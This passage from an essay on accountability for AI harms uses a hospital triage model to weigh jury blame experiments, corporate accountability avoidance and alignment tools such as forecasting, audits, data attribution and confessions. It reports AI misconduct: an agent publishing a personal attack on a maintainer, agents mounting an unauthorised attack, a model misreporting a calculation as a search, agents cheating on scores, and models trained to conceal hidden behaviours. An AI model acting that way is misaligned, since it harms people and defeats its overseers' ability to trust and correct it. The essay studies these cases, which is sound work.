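| First juror, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Second juror, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| Third juror, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

The first juror moved the system's whole share to the deployer. The second divided it among all three parties in proportion to the fault they already had. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's.

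Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the system's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. How common it is depends on where that share should have gone. If the deployer should take all of it, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 73% of the 97 judgements that had given the system some fault. If it should be divided among all three parties in proportion, as the second juror divided it, blame leaked in only 27% of the judgements where this could be calculated. The higher figure depends on the view that the deployer should take the whole share, so the lower one is safer evidence that people treat victims or users worse once they cannot blame the system.

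A small share of fault can cost a victim a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who has lost $100,000 and bears 1% of the fault. Where courts deduct that share, the victim can recover $99,000. Under the older rule of *contributory negligence*, which survives in a few American states, the victim recovers nothing. All three victims in the table would also recover nothing under that rule.

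Learning about such rules made little difference in the third phase. Jurors who learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off moved a party's share across it in 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about proportional rules. Some jurors who moved a share across the cut-off gave new reasons that did not mention money. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

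Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be *jointly and severally liable*, so that a victim can collect full compensation from either of them. This helps when a user who is blamed for part of what the system did has no money. It does not help when the victim is blamed instead. It would not help the triage families either, because the proposal covers only careless parties.

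The experiment has several limits. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Participants judged short written cases individually, whereas jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. No group reconsidered its first answer with the AI system still on the list, so some of the change in answers may have come from second thoughts rather than from the system's removal. The experiment's cases also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, but in the triage case they are separate and each could blame the other.

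The effect on victims was also fairly rare, because three quarters of the judgements gave the system no fault. Leakage raised the victim's share in about 10% of all judgements by the first measure and 3% by the second. In the triage case, though, someone who cannot blame the model may start to wonder why the patient did not bring a relative who could translate.

### How companies avoid answering

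The jurors had no stake in where the blame went, but companies do. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed interviews with 27 people who work on AI in technical, legal and social research roles. It found several ways companies shift responsibility. Disclaimers, terms of service and some design choices pass it to the user. A developer can also blame a supplier, and one engineer imagined the excuse as "I am just using someone else's component." Companies can also describe AI as inevitable or too complex for anyone to control, and one researcher called such practices "accountability washing".

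A subtler method is to name someone as responsible without giving them the authority to intervene, which Nguyen and colleagues call *nominal responsibility*. Kiener's idea of attaching answerability to certain jobs risks creating it. If a hospital makes a junior manager answerable for the triage model but does not let the manager switch it off, the manager becomes a moral crumple zone.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its accounts used a human-looking identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments on the incident took the agent's side. People could see only the agent, so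 they argued with it or defended it, and nobody who could have stopped it had to answer for what it did.

In their analysis, 17 of 20 conditions that undermine accountability were present in this case. They say such conditions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", but they mean as long as the arrangement stays the same. Requiring every agent to have an identifiable operator would remove one of the main obstacles. The interviews are good evidence of the methods companies use but not of how often companies use them, because the team conducted them for a broader project and recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts.

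### What each party owes in the triage case

Kiener's two conditions, contributing to the harm and having an obligation to guard against it, reasonably identify who should answer to the families. Young's model adds parties that did not contribute to the deaths but can help prevent more.

| Party | Does it have to answer for the six deaths? | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Yes, because they chose the model and have a duty of care to their patients | An apology, a full account of each patient's wait, and a change in how they handle short notes |
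| Developer | Yes, because it trained and released the model | An apology, an account of what the model learned and which tests it ran, a correction, and a warning to its other customers |
| Staff | Yes, but only for their own part | A short account of what they saw and did, without having to defend the model |
| Writers of the standard tests | Perhaps, if preventing such failures was part of their job | An explanation of what the tests left out, and better tests |
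| Workers who labelled data | Probably not, if they had no way of knowing what the labels were for | Nothing to the families |
| Birch | No, because its model harmed nobody in this way | A check of its own model once it hears of the shortcut |

The hospitals should be the first to answer to the families, who already know them. Sending grieving people to a software company would add to the problem. Someone with the authority to suspend the model should meet each family, and the developer should give that person whatever they need to explain what happened. The staff should be free to talk to the families but should not have to represent the hospital.

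An honest explanation from the hospital would have to say that the model ranked the patient low because the note was short, and that the note was short because the patient and the staff could barely talk to each other. The second part may be more uncomfortable to admit, since the hospital could have known about that problem for years.

The hospitals also owe an explanation to the families of the 39 other patients who died after the model missed their emergencies, though in most cases it will be that a careful nurse would have missed the signs too.

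Kiener's duty to explain arises when someone asks. This is a problem for the 34 patients who survived an emergency that the model missed because of the shortcut. Some may still be ill because of the delay. The patients are unlikely to ask, because they do not know that a model ranked them, so the hospitals will have to find them and tell them.

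## What alignment work could change

The hospitals can explain the deaths honestly only if somebody can find out what the triage model learned. Alignment work, research on making AI models behave as people intend, could help with that. It might also have prevented the deaths or changed the conclusion about who deserves blame.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe what it would take for people to stay in control of machines that act on their own. They set two conditions:

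- *Tracking*: the machine must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: it must always be possible to trace what the machine does back to at least one person who helped to design or operate it. That person has to understand what the machine can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

Like Fischer and Ravizza's, the account is based on whether the process behind an act responds to reasons, but here the process includes both the machine and the people around it. Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision, so a model that ranks 2 million patients a year could in principle meet both.

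The triage model met neither condition. The hospitals wanted to rank patients by how much danger they were in, but the model ranked them partly by the length of their notes. None of the many people who chose to build and use it understood what it would do to a patient with short notes. Naming a manager as responsible would not have helped, because the manager would not have known either.

Forecasts and audits could give people the knowledge they lacked, and changes in training could give them control. Other methods help trace or explain a decision.

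### Forecasting rare faults

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million uses. The chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%

A fault that occurs once in 10 million uses would occur about 100 times in a billion. Language models answer billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). A developer would need about 30 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once before release.

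One way around this is to measure how close a model comes to misbehaving, even when it behaves well. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each test question. They then measured how the highest probability rose as they added questions, and extrapolated the trend.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 questions has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer can forecast this without seeing any harmful answers.

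Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. When they forecast how likely Anthropic's models were to give out dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and forecasting from 100,000 tests to a billion uses would require four. They also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of questions.

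Angell and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular question by making an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give the same answers. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's risk is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate a risk of that size from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones.

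Testing a model by asking each question once can be very misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when Angell and colleagues took its single most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests at least once. Rewording a request in harmless ways could also change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI tests new models by taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write one instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's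 older tests.

For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model did about as well overall. The worst forecast was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

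Forecasts like these weaken the excuse that nobody could have known, because a developer that has forecast a particular fault has foreseen it even on the narrow view of foreseeability. But somebody first has to decide which faults to count. The triage model's shortcut causes a missed emergency in 1 in 50,000 patients, which is not especially rare. A test on 100,000 patients would include about two of these misses among 13 others, but nobody would have known that those two shared a cause.

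### Auditing for hidden behaviour

An audit looks for behaviour that nobody has named yet. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well audits work by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

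With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of the audits. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The tools helped much less with the models that were hardest to audit. Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or could not tell from noise.

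These figures could be too high for a real audit, because each model had something to find and the investigator was allowed ten guesses, all of which a developer would have to follow up. They could also be too low, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. A shortcut in ranking patients might also be easier to find than flattery, because an investigator can change one feature of a note at a time and see whether the patient's rank changes.

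### Training bad behaviour away

Developers also need a way to change the behaviour they find. Anthropic uses *inoculation prompting* to keep one bad habit from leading to others. The method explicitly allows cheating during training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. A model that cheats with permission is not breaking a rule, so it is less likely to learn to break rules in general. In the experiments that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025, the method prevented wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat.

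After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its training so that more of the scoring considers how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. An agent can now also earn a reward for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. These changes address the persistence that drove the attack, but OpenAI's account of the incident includes no results from the new training.

AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems in small open models. The problems included deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results.

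Each test was scored by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 60% to 70%, for example, closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five tests for each problem and took the geometric mean of the shares, so if a method made no improvement on one of the tests, its combined score was zero. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test.

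The leading methods for all ten problems also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning agent method was the best of about 150.

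Chen and colleagues judged that 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

The agents could do this because somebody had already built tests for the ten problems. Chen and colleagues note that an unknown or very rare failure has no score to improve. Without a test for reliance on note length, the same agents would have left the triage model's shortcut in place.

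### From an output back to the data and the people

After a model causes harm, investigators may want to know which training examples led it to do so. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls identifying them a fundamental open problem. The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for millions of examples is impractical.

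*Influence functions* estimate how a training text affects a model's output without retraining the model. Researchers can calculate how training on any piece of text would change the model's weights. If two texts would change the weights in similar ways, training on one makes the model more likely to produce the other.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Training on the harmful output would move them by (2, 1), training on example A by (1, 1) and training on example B by (−1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives A a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and B a score of 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −2. Example A probably made the harmful output more likely, and B probably made it less likely. More elaborate versions of this method correct for how sensitive the model's errors are to each change in the weights.

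In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores point to the right examples. They trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical feature, so they could be fairly sure which sentences had taught it. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or feature.

Estimates of how training examples affect a model may be good enough for cleaning up a dataset. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in a training set in about an hour on eight chips, then removed the 20% whose effects were most similar to those of unsafe answers. This reduced the success rate of one kind of attack on the trained models by up to 22%, and the models mostly kept their abilities. Many of the removed examples looked harmless.

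They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, comparing examples of secure and insecure code with the harmful answers of models trained on the insecure code. In one model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, but in another the figure was only 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A court should be more careful with training data attribution scores than an engineer needs to be. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that if two methods disagree, an expert witness could choose the one that suits the client.

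To meet the tracing condition, investigators must identify a person, but even a method with a perfect score would lead them only to a document. If a method identifies 1,000 short notes, investigators still need records of who selected them, who chose the tests and who approved the release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules about who can stop a training or test run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules are much simpler than influence functions, but they probably do more to meet the tracing condition.

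### Getting an explanation out of a model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. It has had some success when researchers knew what to look for, as when Wang and colleagues found a pattern behind emergent misalignment and weakened that pattern. It has done less well at finding unknown problems. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders gave the investigator little help, and the best tools for looking inside a model did worse than the best ways of prompting it.

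A researcher could look inside the triage model for a pattern that tracks the length of a note, switch it off, and see whether the rankings change. This would be better evidence than the model's own explanation of its rankings, which may be false. But the researcher would first have to suspect that note length affected the rankings.

OpenAI has also trained GPT-5 to report its own misconduct. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in a quarter of the training the model did a task and then wrote a separate report on whether it had followed OpenAI's safety policy. The training in those cases applied only to the report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents this as an early proof of concept. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average.

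A model can confess only to something it recognises as wrong. Some of the Hugging Face agents wrote that their attack was probably unauthorised, so training them to confess might have produced a useful warning. The triage model had nothing to confess, because it followed its instructions and nobody had told it that the length of a note should not matter.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting better explanations alone to close responsibility gaps. For instance, a hospital will not get an explanation from the developer if it never asks for one.

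### A published standard

Judging whether a model has misbehaved requires a description of how it was supposed to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains the reasons for most of its guidance and gives high priority to not undermining human oversight.

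A published standard could make a victim's case easier to prove. The triage families have no copy of the model without the shortcut to compare it with, but they could compare it with a specification if the developer had published one.

But a specification built on broad values doesn't settle many cases. The triage developer could argue that its model minimises harm because it misses fewer emergencies than the old method. A narrower rule would be more useful. If the developer had promised that two patients with the same symptoms would get the same rank, however long their notes were, an engineer could have tested the model against that promise before release, and a judge could apply it afterwards.

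Developers may therefore prefer vague standards. Some vagueness is justified, though, because even a long list of narrow rules will leave out whatever its writers didn't think of.

### The price of looking

Better tools can make it negligent for a developer to skip checks that it could once reasonably skip. On the earlier figures, checking for 200 shortcuts would cost the triage developer $20 million and prevent an expected loss of $3 million, so it could reasonably skip the checks. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for model use by an AI agent doing research, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. If the $100,000 cost of each check were all human labour, and an AI agent could do the work in the same number of hours, all 200 checks would cost about $530,000. That is less than the expected loss, so skipping them could be negligent.

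If an AI audit has a 58% chance of finding the shortcut, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, it prevents an expected loss of 58% of $3 million, or $1.74 million. That is still more than three times the audit's cost, so skipping it would now be careless. The estimate leaves out the cost of computing and supervision, but it shows how a fall in the price of testing can change whether a developer is judged careless, even if its behavior stays the same.

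Until courts expect such audits, however, the law may reward developers for not looking. The table gives the developer's expected costs, leaving out repairs.

| Rule | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, before courts expect audits | Nothing | $530,000 |
| Negligence, once courts expect audits | $3 million | $530,000 |
| Strict liability | $3 million | About $1.8 million |

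In the first row, the developer saves money by staying ignorant, whereas under strict liability it has a reason to investigate from the start. The $1.8 million is the cost of the audit plus the 42% of the expected loss that the audit would not prevent.

In the second row, the families have to prove that the audit would probably have found the shortcut. They can if the best available audit succeeds 58% of the time, but not at 35.5%. A developer can therefore skip an unreliable audit that would have been worth its cost and still escape liability for negligence.

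Forecasts can also create legal risk, because a developer that writes down how often it expects a fault has created evidence that it foresaw the harm. OpenAI nevertheless finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, and then published its worst errors. If courts treated every such forecast as an admission of fault, other companies would have a good reason not to make any. Courts can encourage forecasting by making clear that a forecast alone does not prove negligence.

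### Whether the tools can keep up

More capable agents may create new gaps faster than researchers close the old ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted, along with the agents' transcripts. The investigators focused on the week of the attack and spent less time on the earlier warning signs.

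Long tasks also slow the search for fixes. In 48 hours, an AI researcher can make at most 96 half-hour attempts to fix a problem. If the problem appears only after an agent has worked for two days, the researcher can make only one. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than the models' abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

More capable models can also speed up the search. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. An AI model doing research can therefore make useful progress on a model somewhat stronger than itself, at least on problems it can measure.

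People may trust such work too much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research, even with no intent to sabotage it, could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then believe its model was safe, and might have taken every precaution a court could ask for. If the model later did serious harm, it would be hard to find anyone who deserved blame.

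The tools therefore look more promising for a model with one narrow job than for agents that can choose their own methods. Engineers can rerun the triage model on the same note repeatedly, changing one thing each time, but so many agents influenced one another in the attack on Hugging Face that it can't be rerun under the same conditions.

### Which method would have changed the triage case

Auditing had the best chance of preventing the six deaths, because it doesn't require anyone to suspect the shortcut in advance.

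| Method | Would it have changed the triage case? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Probably not, because nobody knew which missed emergencies to count |
| Auditing | Probably, if the investigator had varied the notes one feature at a time |
| Changes in training | Only once somebody had a test for reliance on note length |
| Data attribution | Perhaps after the first death, by pointing to old records with short notes and minor complaints |
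| Interpretability | It could have confirmed a suspicion, but might not have raised one |
| Self-reporting | No, because the model had broken no rule that it could recognise |
| A published standard | Yes, if it had included a rule about note length or language that somebody then tested |

If an audit had found the shortcut and the developer had released the model anyway, the developer would have deserved blame for the deaths. Releasing it would have been at least negligent, and probably reckless.

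Even without using note length as a shortcut, the model could not have ranked a patient by symptoms that nobody wrote down. A better repair would have the model flag notes that are too short to judge, so that a nurse could go back to the patient with an interpreter. That would come closer to meeting the tracking condition, because the hospital as a whole would respond to how ill the patient was.
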